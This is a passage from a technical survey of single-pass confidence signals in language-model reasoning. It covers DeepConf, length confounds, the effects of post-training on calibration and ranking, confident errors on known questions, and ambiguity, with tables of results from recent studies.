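Averaging over thousands of tokens can hide a short stretch where the reasoning went wrong. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) therefore averages only the least probable 10% of a chain's tokens, wherever they occur. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, look for a weak stretch instead. Their method, DeepConf, starts with the $k$ most probable tokens at each position $i$ and computes

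$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_i^{(j)}.$$

Despite the minus sign, a higher value means more confidence. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, which the minus sign makes positive. With $k = 3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11.

DeepConf averages $C_i$ over a sliding window, typically 2,048 tokens long. A chain's score can then be its lowest window average, the mean of its lowest 10% of window averages, or the average over its "tail", the last 2,048 tokens.

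Fu and colleagues use these scores to choose an answer from many attempts at the same problem. They generate 512 solutions, keep the most confident tenth and take a vote among them, weighted by confidence. The table shows the percentage of competition mathematics problems solved when each solution is scored on its tail.

| Model | Problems | One attempt | Majority of 512 | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
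| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

The gains for DeepSeek-8B are large, but filtering didn't improve Qwen3-32B's results here and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's HMMT score by four points. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to confident wrong solutions. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. They repeated each test 64 times by drawing from a fixed pool of solutions, which averages out the randomness of the draws but doesn't increase the number of problems.

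None of these figures measures calibration, and they are little help in judging whether to trust a single answer. A score could pick the best of 512 attempts at each problem and still give its highest values to a problem the model always gets wrong. Generating that many attempts also takes far more computation than a single pass. DeepConf can reduce the computation by abandoning an attempt once a window's score falls below a threshold set from 16 complete attempts. Its more aggressive version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than 512 full attempts, with accuracy between 0.9 points lower and 7.8 points higher. Part of the saving comes from a separate rule that stops generating attempts once the votes agree.

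### Confidence or length

Solution length may explain why the lowest-window score predicts correctness. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, generated 16 solutions to each of 500 problems with a small 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The lowest-window score had an AUROC of 0.585 on MATH and 0.625 on GSM8K, while preferring the shorter solution gave 0.715 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of the confidence score that length could predict, its AUROC was 0.486 and 0.520, no better than chance.

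This is partly because a longer chain has more windows, so the lowest average confidence among them tends to be lower even if nothing goes wrong. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly eliminate this effect if confidence fluctuated independently from token to token, but confidence drifts slowly, and averaging doesn't remove the drifts. Mallappa showed this within individual MATH solutions. As the text examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window's confidence fell by 0.74, but by only 0.15 after the same tokens were shuffled.

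Stopping weak attempts early didn't help either. With half the full compute on MATH, simply generating fewer solutions gave 90.0% accuracy, against 88.4% for the best stopping rule. These results don't refute DeepConf, because Fu and colleagues used much larger models, harder problems and far more attempts. Only 31 of the MATH problems had both right and wrong solutions to compare. But *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also reports that DeepConf-style scores hardly changed the majority vote with 128 attempts per question, except when filtering left very few voters.

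The length of a chain is itself a useful single-pass signal, and it doesn't require token probabilities. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that length achieved AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 on MATH problems, across eight models with and without special training in reasoning. Those figures compare different problems, so they include the effect of difficulty. Fitting the signal on one benchmark and using it on another lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.22. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median length of wrong chains was 1.3 to 4.8 times that of right ones, but the lengths overlapped so much that length is a poor guide to whether any one answer is right.

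### Early tokens and words such as "wait"

When a model is uncertain may matter more than how uncertain it is on average. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) summarised each chain by the model's uncertainty near the beginning, middle and end, how fast that uncertainty fell, and how closely it followed a straight line. A logistic regression on these features predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B was right on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.78. Average confidence over the whole chain, calculated from the full next-token distributions, scored 0.49, about chance. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct chains than in incorrect ones.

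The best AUROC on GSM8K from only the first 300 tokens was 0.80. A model without special training in reasoning can often finish one of these problems in about that many tokens, so 300 tokens may not be very early. Unlike average confidence, the method needs labels. On a set of logic puzzles, it was close to chance for two of the five models.

Keramati, Cheok and colleagues looked at a much shorter opening in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026). They had GPT-4o mini argue for and against the merits of school essays, and GPT-5 mini grade the arguments. The range of the log-probabilities over the first three tokens was often the best predictor of the grade, but the rank correlations were only about 0.2 to 0.3. For arguments in favour of one set of essays, the median log-probability over the whole response did better, at 0.38. This is weak evidence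 about detecting wrong answers, because they picked the best of many features after seeing the results, and the target was another model's grade of the argument.

Another candidate is particular words. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a model begins a new paragraph with each word. For a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, "Wait" averaged 15% in chains that ended in a correct answer and 26% in those that didn't. "Therefore" averaged 4.1% in correct chains and 1.6% in incorrect ones. The words that distinguished correct chains from incorrect ones were similar across three sizes of this model but changed with the training. For example, "The" was associated with correct answers in this model but with incorrect ones in QwQ-32B, which started from the same base model.

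A low-confidence "wait" is not evidence of a mistake at that point. Fu and colleagues suggest that confidence drops at such words disrupt the reasoning and lead to errors, but Mallappa found the same drop in correct and incorrect chains, with confidence recovering over about 50 tokens in both. Incorrect chains contained only slightly more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 on the MATH problems. Hwang and colleagues distinguish a "wait" that comes before the model's answer has formed, which often leads the model to reconsider, from a later one that only rechecks a result. Discarding every chain that contains a "wait" would remove many in which the model had caught its own error.

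## What post-training does to token probabilities

Most language models that people use are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. The developer may train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), reward answers that people or another model prefer, or reward correct ones. All of these methods change the token probabilities, and therefore every score based on them.

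In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where a single token, the letter, is the whole answer. They also briefly tested one fine-tuned model and found it quite miscalibrated, as Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh note in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that calibration got worse after post-training. Developers seem to have stopped publishing such results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration figures in none. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working with open models, and the experiments on reinforcement learning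 mostly use small ones.

### Why prediction favours calibration and reward doesn't

Pretraining minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, a model gives its first choice a probability of 0.7, but that choice is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is $-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3$, or 0.696. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673, its minimum.

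Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no rule such as "wherever the confidence is 70%, lower it" would reduce its loss. To apply this result to real models, they assume that pretraining has already made any such correction that is easy to learn. This is plausible, but they have only partial proofs of it.

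Rewards work differently. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that samples its first choice with probability $q$ on the same questions earns on average

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.$$

The reward is 0.52 at the calibrated value, $q = 0.6$, and 0.60 at $q = 1$. The reward is highest when the model is certain, although its first choice is still wrong 40% of the time.

Developers often limit this by subtracting a penalty, $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the one they started from. The best policy is then

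$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\big(r(y)/\lambda\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $r(y)$ the average reward for answer $y$. If the first choice starts at 0.6, its probability ends at 0.65 with $\lambda = 1$ and at 0.92 with $\lambda = 0.1$. How overconfident the model becomes therefore depends on a setting that the developer chooses.

### Entropy collapse

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, tracked the sharpening in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), using scores from another model. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The entropy of the first token of the response fell with every pass through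 the data.

Tomihari's explanation is that each update raises the probability of a token the model has just sampled, and the model mostly samples tokens it already favours. The hidden states for different texts also point in similar directions (their average cosine similarity was 0.61), so rewarding a token in one context tends to raise its probability in others.

Reinforcement learning steadily sharpens token probabilities only if tokens that are already likely receive higher rewards than the others. Suppose a token has probability 0.8. The update raises its logit in proportion to 0.2 when the model samples it, and lowers it in proportion to 0.8 when the model samples something else. If every answer receives the same reward, these changes cancel on average, because 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues,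 2025) cites two studies that trace the loss of entropy to likely tokens with higher rewards.

Falling first-token entropy isn't evidence of miscalibration either. For example, one of Tomihari's prompts asks for a description of two children playing with a ball. The description could begin in many good ways, and a model that concentrates probability on one of them hasn't become overconfident about any fact.

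Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and compared the average log-probability per token in right and wrong responses. Before training, the average was generally higher for right responses. After training, it had risen for both groups and the gap between them had narrowed. Adding a training term that pushed entropy down strengthened this effect, while terms that pushed entropy up weakened it.

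The narrower gap may mean that right and wrong responses have become harder to tell apart, as Jin and colleagues infer, but the gap between two averages doesn't determine how well log-probabilities rank right responses above wrong ones. If both groups are normally distributed, a gap of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group gives an AUROC of 0.76, and so does a gap of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Training that shrinks all the log-probabilities towards zero would narrow the gap even if their order stayed the same.

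Entropy collapse can also be prevented. When Jin and colleagues added a term that held entropy near its starting level, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept rising and ended higher than without the term. Allowing larger probability increases for improbable tokens that led to good answers also prevented the collapse.

### Keeping the model close to where it started

In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how the KL penalty affects calibration by training Qwen2.5-3B using GRPO with and without the penalty. Without it, accuracy on MATH rose from 0.41 to 0.61, but the ECE rose from about 0.10 to 0.21 and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 0.49 to 0.35. With it, accuracy on MATH rose to 0.51, the ECE rose to 0.125, and accuracy on TruthfulQA hardly changed. The penalty therefore prevented most of the harm to calibration and TruthfulQA accuracy, but it also halved the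 gain on MATH.

This experiment measures confidence as the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the majority. That share isn't a token probability, but the two should rise together when training concentrates the distribution.

The experiment also tested rewards and penalties separately, and showed that post-training can distort confidence in either direction. Only rewarding right answers gave an ECE of 0.19 and made the model overconfident. Only penalizing wrong answers gave an ECE of 0.24 and made the model unsure even of answers it got right.

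The ordinary penalty depends on the logarithm of the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which has no upper limit. CARE-RFT, the method the paper is named after, replaces the old probability in that ratio with a mixture of the two, $\alpha \pi + (1-\alpha)\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If a token rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the ordinary logarithm is 6.2. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, the CARE-RFT logarithm is 0.22 and can never exceed $\log(1/0.8)$. The model can then adopt a new line of reasoning with little penalty, while the penalty for pushing a token's probability towards zero remains unlimited. Li, Cao and colleagues report that this matches the reasoning gains of unconstrained training and restores the calibration of the starting model.

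### Pretrained and chat versions of the same model

Developers combine several kinds of post-training, so the practical comparison is between a model's pretrained and finished versions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares these versions for six open models on MMLU, using the probabilities of the answer letters. It also separates the effect of training from the effect of the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. The table gives the ECE.

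| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| **Mean** | **0.06** | **0.19** | **0.22** |

Accuracy rose and calibration worsened in every case, mostly because of the training and only slightly because of the format. Calibration worsened less in the larger model of each family. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B, the ECE of 0.42 matches the share of wrong answers, as would happen if the model gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1.

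The researchers then tested for a bias towards the model's own answers. They showed each post-trained model a question with an answer, placed either in the model's turn or in the user's, and asked whether the answer was correct. The probability of "True" was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the model's turn. The model's stated confidence rose by up to 27 points on average. For GPT-5.2, the only closed model they tested, the probability of "True" rose by 8 points.

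This bias affects how a model judges a finished answer, so it doesn't show that the answer's own token probabilities are too high. It also isn't clear that post-training causes the bias, because the comparison uses chat turns and includes no models that were only pretrained. Still, moving the answer into the user's turn improves a model's check of its own work without any other changes.

### Distorted scale or damaged ranking

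The ECE figures above all measure errors in the scale of the probabilities, which recalibration can correct. They don't show whether post-training also scrambles the ranking of answers by probability, and recalibration couldn't undo that.

Plaut and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that token probabilities still tend to rank correct answers above wrong ones after post-training. They tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with two prompts each, and recorded the probability of the letter the model chose. Most of the models were overconfident, but for the ten most accurate, the AUROC was significantly above chance in 99 of 100 tests. AUROC rose with accuracy across models (correlation 0.83), from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which answered 29% of the questions correctly, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87%. Calibration error did not correlate significantly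 with accuracy.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it. However, they didn't test any pretrained versions. An AUROC of 0.86 rules out complete erasure, but the pretrained GPT-4 might have scored higher. In tests on code, Bouchard and colleagues found that token entropy ranked the programs of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 fairly well, but they also had no results from before post-training to compare against.

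Three 2026 studies of recalibration are sometimes relevant here, although the first two concern confidence that a model states in words:

- In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), isotonic regression cut the ECE of 23,391 answers from 0.278 to 0.008, while the AUROC went from 0.721 to 0.720.
- *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied temperature scaling to a model after reinforcement learning on answers with a known solution. The fitted temperature on medical questions was about 48, which turns a stated 99% into 52%. The ranking, and so the benefit from withholding doubtful answers, stayed exactly the same.
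- *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) tested models that answer questions about another model's internal values. Recalibration gave a low ECE even to scores that were higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

The last result is a reminder that a low ECE after recalibration is no evidence of a good ranking.

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared one model before and after different kinds of training. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had ordinary post-training, and trained three versions of it further on the same mathematics problems, each with a different method: imitation of correct solutions by a larger model, GRPO, and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and the larger model supplies a target distribution for each token.

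Confidence was the DeepConf measure, which is based on the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The first column of the table shows how well confidence at a single position, before the model has written anything, predicts whether a majority vote over its solutions will be right. The other columns give the percentage of problems solved by voting over all the solutions and over only the most confident tenth. All figures are averages over four sets of competition and school problems.

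| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | All solutions | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

GRPO damaged the ranking before reasoning, but the score still carried information, because its AUROC of 0.320 is well below chance. The model now tended to be more confident at the start of problems it would fail than at the start of those it would solve. On MATH500, the largest of the four sets, the AUROC was 0.255, so reversing the score would give 0.745, better than the starting model's 0.613. Isotonic regression can't correct the ranking because it can't reverse an order. A Platt curve with a negative slope could, but only if someone had labelled answers and noticed the reversal.

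After reasoning, the ranking changes. Confidence averaged over the whole solution was most useful in the GRPO model, where filtering gained 5.4 points. Li, Du and colleagues found that this model's confidence is uninformative early in a solution and becomes reliable once the model has settled on an approach. In the distilled model, early confidence is useful, but later confidence can be higher for wrong solutions than for correct ones.

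Discarding nine tenths of the votes makes a majority less reliable, so filtering can lower accuracy even when the confidence score is somewhat informative. The losses from filtering in the other two models are therefore weaker evidence of a bad ranking than they seem. For the imitation model on AIME 2024, the solution with the highest confidence was right 26.7% of the time. Accuracy without filtering or voting seems to have been 18.8%, so confidence was still somewhat informative in that case.

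Reinforcement learning can change the ranking as well as the scale of token probabilities, and the effect depends on where in the text one reads them. The direct evidence for this comes from one 7-billion-parameter model tested on four sets of mathematics problems, two of which have only 30 problems each. For short factual answers from large models, the evidence still favours the view that post-training distorts the scale but preserves the ranking.

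### Calibration over meanings

Some kinds of post-training may harm calibration more than others. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues ties calibration to log loss. Supervised fine-tuning also uses log loss, so they expected it to do little harm and reward-based methods to do more. They also expected calibration to hold for meanings as well as tokens. For example, among questions where 70% of a model's answers mean the same thing, that meaning would be right about 70% of the time.

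To correct its confidence in "Paris", a model has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, whether the answer begins with "Paris", "It's" or "The capital". It can learn to do this only if it can predict, before writing anything, how likely its answer is to mean "Paris". That is easy for a capital city and hard for a long calculation, so by this argument calibration should fail when the model reasons before answering.

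The tests covered more than 650 runs on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with 50 sampled answers to each question. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered directly, in a word or a full sentence, and so were models with under a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. In a closer comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the pretrained and supervised versions were fairly well calibrated. The version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly worse calibrated.

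Reasoning broke calibration even in pretrained models, making them underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, even though it made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

None of this makes a pretrained model's single-pass scores well calibrated for open-ended answers, because a single pass gives only the probability of one wording of the answer. The theory also doesn't cover ranking.

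Pretrained models are also a poor standard for long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of a model's own writing with its log loss on human writing, which should match. In pretrained models of up to 72 billion parameters, entropy started near the log loss but rose as the text went on, because small errors led to unfamiliar text and more errors. Larger models were hardly better on stories and encyclopedia articles. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, so some of the sharpening corrects a real fault. It also raised the log loss on human text, and in the largest models it left the entropy too low.

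### Prompts and definitions

The size of any shift in calibration also depends on the prompt and on how confidence is defined. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, with five versions of each prompt. Putting the instruction before the text to be classified, instead of after it, lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on news topics from 75% to 28%. If the model's average confidence had stayed the same, its ECE would have been at least 0.23 under one of the two arrangements. The same change made little difference on the two reasoning benchmarks.

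The definition of an answer's token probability affects measured calibration about as much as post-training did in the comparison on MMLU. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.06 and the other three letters a total of 0.04, with the remaining 0.90 on words such as "The" or "Let". The raw confidence in "A" is 0.06. Dividing it by the four letters' total of 0.10 gives a normalized confidence of 0.60. Researchers report both as the token probability of the answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that switching between them changed the ECE by an average of 0.149 over 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, or by 0.114 after they fixed an inconsistency in how they identified the model's answer. The largest differences came with prompts that included examples or asked for reasoning. In one case with Mistral 7B, the ECE was 0.891 with raw confidence and 0.066 with normalized confidence.

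## Confident errors and ambiguous questions

A language model asked for a prime number below 10 might assign a probability of 0.25 to each of 2, 3, 5 and 7. Its token entropy is then ln 4, or 1.39 nats, even though all four answers are correct. On a question with only one correct answer, the same model might assign 0.98 to a false answer and 0.02 to the true one. The entropy is then only 0.10 nats, but the model's answer is nearly always wrong. A system that withholds high-entropy answers would therefore withhold the correct primes before the false answer.

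The case against single-pass signals rests on pairs like this. Token probabilities, margins and entropies all measure how uncertain a model is, but a model can be uncertain when its answer is correct or confident when it is wrong. Recalibration can't fix this if it keeps the scores in the same order. A signal can have an AUROC of 0.8 and still fail in both ways. How much these failures matter depends on how often they occur and whether another signal from the same pass can tell the cases apart.

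### Ignorance and variety

Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, so learning more would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew everything relevant, as with the toss of a fair coin. The uncertainty in ambiguous questions is aleatoric. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of a question about what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. A model can split its probability evenly between "anagram" and "dyslexia" without missing any facts, because both are good answers. An even split between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia has the same probabilities, but in that case the model is missing a fact.

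A standard way to separate the two kinds is to imagine $K$ models, each a plausible result of the same training, and to average their predictions $p_k$ into $\bar{p}$. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, \bar{p}).$$

The first part is the uncertainty inside each model and counts as aleatoric, while the second is the disagreement between models and counts as epistemic. If two models each give probability 0.5 to both of two answers, the total is 0.69, all of it in the first part. If one model instead gives probability 1 to the first answer and the other gives probability 1 to the second, the total is still 0.69, but all of it is in the second part. The average distribution is the same in both cases, so no formula applied to it can recover the split. An ordinary language model supplies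 only one distribution for each token.

Even an ensemble would miss some confident errors, because both parts of the uncertainty are close to zero when every model has learned the same false claim. Some researchers therefore use "epistemic" in a second sense, for the distance between the model's distribution and the true one. By that measure, the model that gave the truth a probability of 0.02 is far off (its log loss is 3.9), although its output distribution doesn't show this.

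*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov and colleagues, 2025) uses this second sense in a proof. As Staliūnaitė and colleagues summarise it, scores based on agreement among samples or among models are guaranteed to correlate with epistemic uncertainty only when aleatoric uncertainty is zero. If only one answer is right, any probability the model gives to other answers is error. But when the true distribution may itself be spread out, the same spread in the model's answers can match it exactly or reflect complete ignorance. The theorem removes the guarantee in these cases but doesn't establish how badly a score will do on the questions people ask.

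### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors that a lack of knowledge couldn't explain. They first had each model answer questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, using a prompt with three worked examples. The model answered each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. A question counted as known only if all six answers matched the reference exactly.

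They then asked the known questions again in one of two settings, each with a single worked example. In the first, a child asks for help with a big school project. In the second, two students, Alice and Bob, face a hard test. Alice is the smarter of the two, Bob only needs to pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The researchers counted any question the model now got wrong as an error despite knowledge. They threw out doubtful cases, such as answers that were synonyms of the right one, which removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors.

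To decide which of these errors were confident, they measured certainty $C$ in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer, its margin over the runner-up, and semantic entropy. They placed the threshold where it made the fewest mistakes on equal numbers of right and wrong answers:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \Big( \#\{\text{wrong answers with } C > t\} + \#\{\text{right answers with } C < t\} \Big).$$

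Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold, depending on the model, the setting and the measure. Certainty on errors did not fall with model size. For Gemma 2 27B, it was about the same as for the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly higher.

The range of 10% to 40% is roughly what any imperfect score would produce. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The best threshold lies halfway between them, and an AUROC of 0.80 then leaves 28% of the wrong answers above it. Shares of 10% and 40% correspond to AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.64, which is about the range that token probabilities reach on factual questions. The experiment's new finding is that a differently worded prompt would have avoided many of the errors above the threshold.

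Instruction tuning raised the first-token probabilities of errors. In the child setting, about 20% of errors by the base version of Mistral 7B had a first-token probability above 0.5, while about 20% of errors by the instruction-tuned version had one above 0.9. This fits the evidence that post-training inflates confidence. A cut-off of 0.5 carried over from the base model would miss many more errors, though the probabilities may still rank answers as well as before if those of correct answers also rose.

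Simhi and colleagues also tested whether the confident errors were just noise. They compared the confident errors from each setting using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. When they measured confidence by first-token probability, the similarity ranged from 18% to 36% across six models and two question datasets. Random subsets of the errors of the same size overlapped by only 3% to 13%. With semantic entropy, the overlap was smaller, at 7% to 27%, but still above chance.

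So a question that produces a confident error in one setting tends to produce one in the other. The certainty was therefore not a fluke of one prompt. The overlap is weaker evidence for Simhi and colleagues' conclusion that confident errors are a separate kind of error. If each question has its own typical level of certainty, any group of errors chosen by certainty will overlap more between settings than a random group. The least certain errors might overlap just as much, and running the same test on them would help show whether confident errors are distinct.

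### More natural prompts

In the Alice and Bob setting, Bob is supposed to be the weaker student, so a model that continues the story with a wrong answer may be predicting Bob accurately. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this objection with 56 ordinary prompts that human annotators rated as neutral, some of them modelled on real requests for help. It also tests prompts that demand accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

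Across all these settings, the models got 3% to 14% of their known questions wrong. Here is the percentage of those errors that were confident under the ordinary prompts, for the four models with the fullest results.

| Model | TriviaQA: token probability | TriviaQA: semantic entropy | Natural Questions: token probability | Natural Questions: semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 39.6 | 20.0 |
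| Mistral 7B Instruct | 22.4 | 22.8 | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 27.4 | 14.9 | 30.1 | 19.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 24.8 | 20.7 | 28.7 | 24.0 |

The average rates ranged from 9% to 43% across all the models and measures. Semantic entropy usually missed fewer of these errors than token probability did, but it still missed between a ninth and a third of them, and for the instruction-tuned Mistral it missed slightly more. Sampling therefore does not catch all confident errors. In the earlier experiments, a score based on the diversity of sampled answers missed more errors than first-token probability did.

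The two Mistral rows also compare the model before and after instruction tuning, with a separate threshold fitted to each version. When confidence was measured by token probability, the share of confident errors rose on TriviaQA and fell on Natural Questions after tuning, so refitting the threshold seems to offset much of the errors' shift toward higher confidence. The share rose on both datasets when confidence was measured by semantic entropy.

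These are shares of a fairly small group of errors. Under ordinary prompts, Mistral 7B failed on about 5% of the TriviaQA questions and 9% of the Natural Questions that it had previously answered correctly six times out of six. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives confident errors on roughly 1% and 4% of those questions. The total number of confident errors must be higher, since both studies leave out questions whose answers the model doesn't know or has learned wrongly. For example, a question that the model answers with a common misconception would be excluded because the model would fail the first test.

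"Knowing" also overstates what the first test measures, which is whether a model can produce the answer after three examples. The second prompt contains only one example. The researchers checked the label by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's hidden states to push it towards truthful answers. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. This gap supports the distinction between the two groups, though steering left most errors on known questions uncorrected.

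Simhi and colleagues report that certainty-based methods, which did well on errors in general, did much worse on confident errors. Part of this drop follows by definition, since they selected these errors for scoring as certain. A hidden-state probe's performance fell much less, so the model does seem to contain the information needed to catch some of these errors.

### Questions with more than one answer

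The other sceptical argument is that uncertainty signals can produce false alarms. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this on AmbigQA, a set of real search questions, over half of which have several acceptable answers depending on how they are read. An answer counted as right if it matched any of the references. The researchers trained small networks to predict errors from six uncertainty scores, each computed using ten sampled answers. The simplest score, labelled "sequence probability" below, is the highest sequence probability among the samples, so it is closely related to a single-pass score. The table gives the PRR.

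| Score | Llama 3.1 8B: clear | Llama 3.1 8B: ambiguous | Qwen3 14B: clear | Qwen3 14B: ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| SAR | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| All six together | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

Every score is substantially less useful on ambiguous questions, and combining all six doesn't make up the loss. Semantic entropy loses about as much as sequence probability. It was designed to ignore differences in wording, but "anagram" and "dyslexia" differ in meaning, so it counts a choice between them as uncertainty.

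A PRR of 0.3 to 0.5 is still far better than random, but in Tomov and colleagues' experiments, scores fell close to random on ambiguous questions. The two studies measure somewhat different things, which may explain part of the difference. A score can poorly measure how far a model's distribution is from the true one and still help predict whether an answer will match any of several references. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yang and colleagues on questions with multiple answers, in which the largest logit and stated confidence became much less useful while entropy and agreement among samples remained useful. The evidence supports the claim that ambiguity weakens these scores, but not that it makes them worthless.

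In medicine, the problem is often instead that the question is ambiguous. A patient who asks whether ibuprofen is safe for pain has left out the facts that decide the answer, and a good score would show that something is missing. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite clear medical exam questions by dropping clinical details, blurring descriptions or adding mild contradictions. They then tested whether uncertainty scores could tell the rewritten questions from the clear ones, using four models and three sets of questions. These are the lowest and highest AUROCs.

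| Score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| RAUQ | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.89 | 1.00 |

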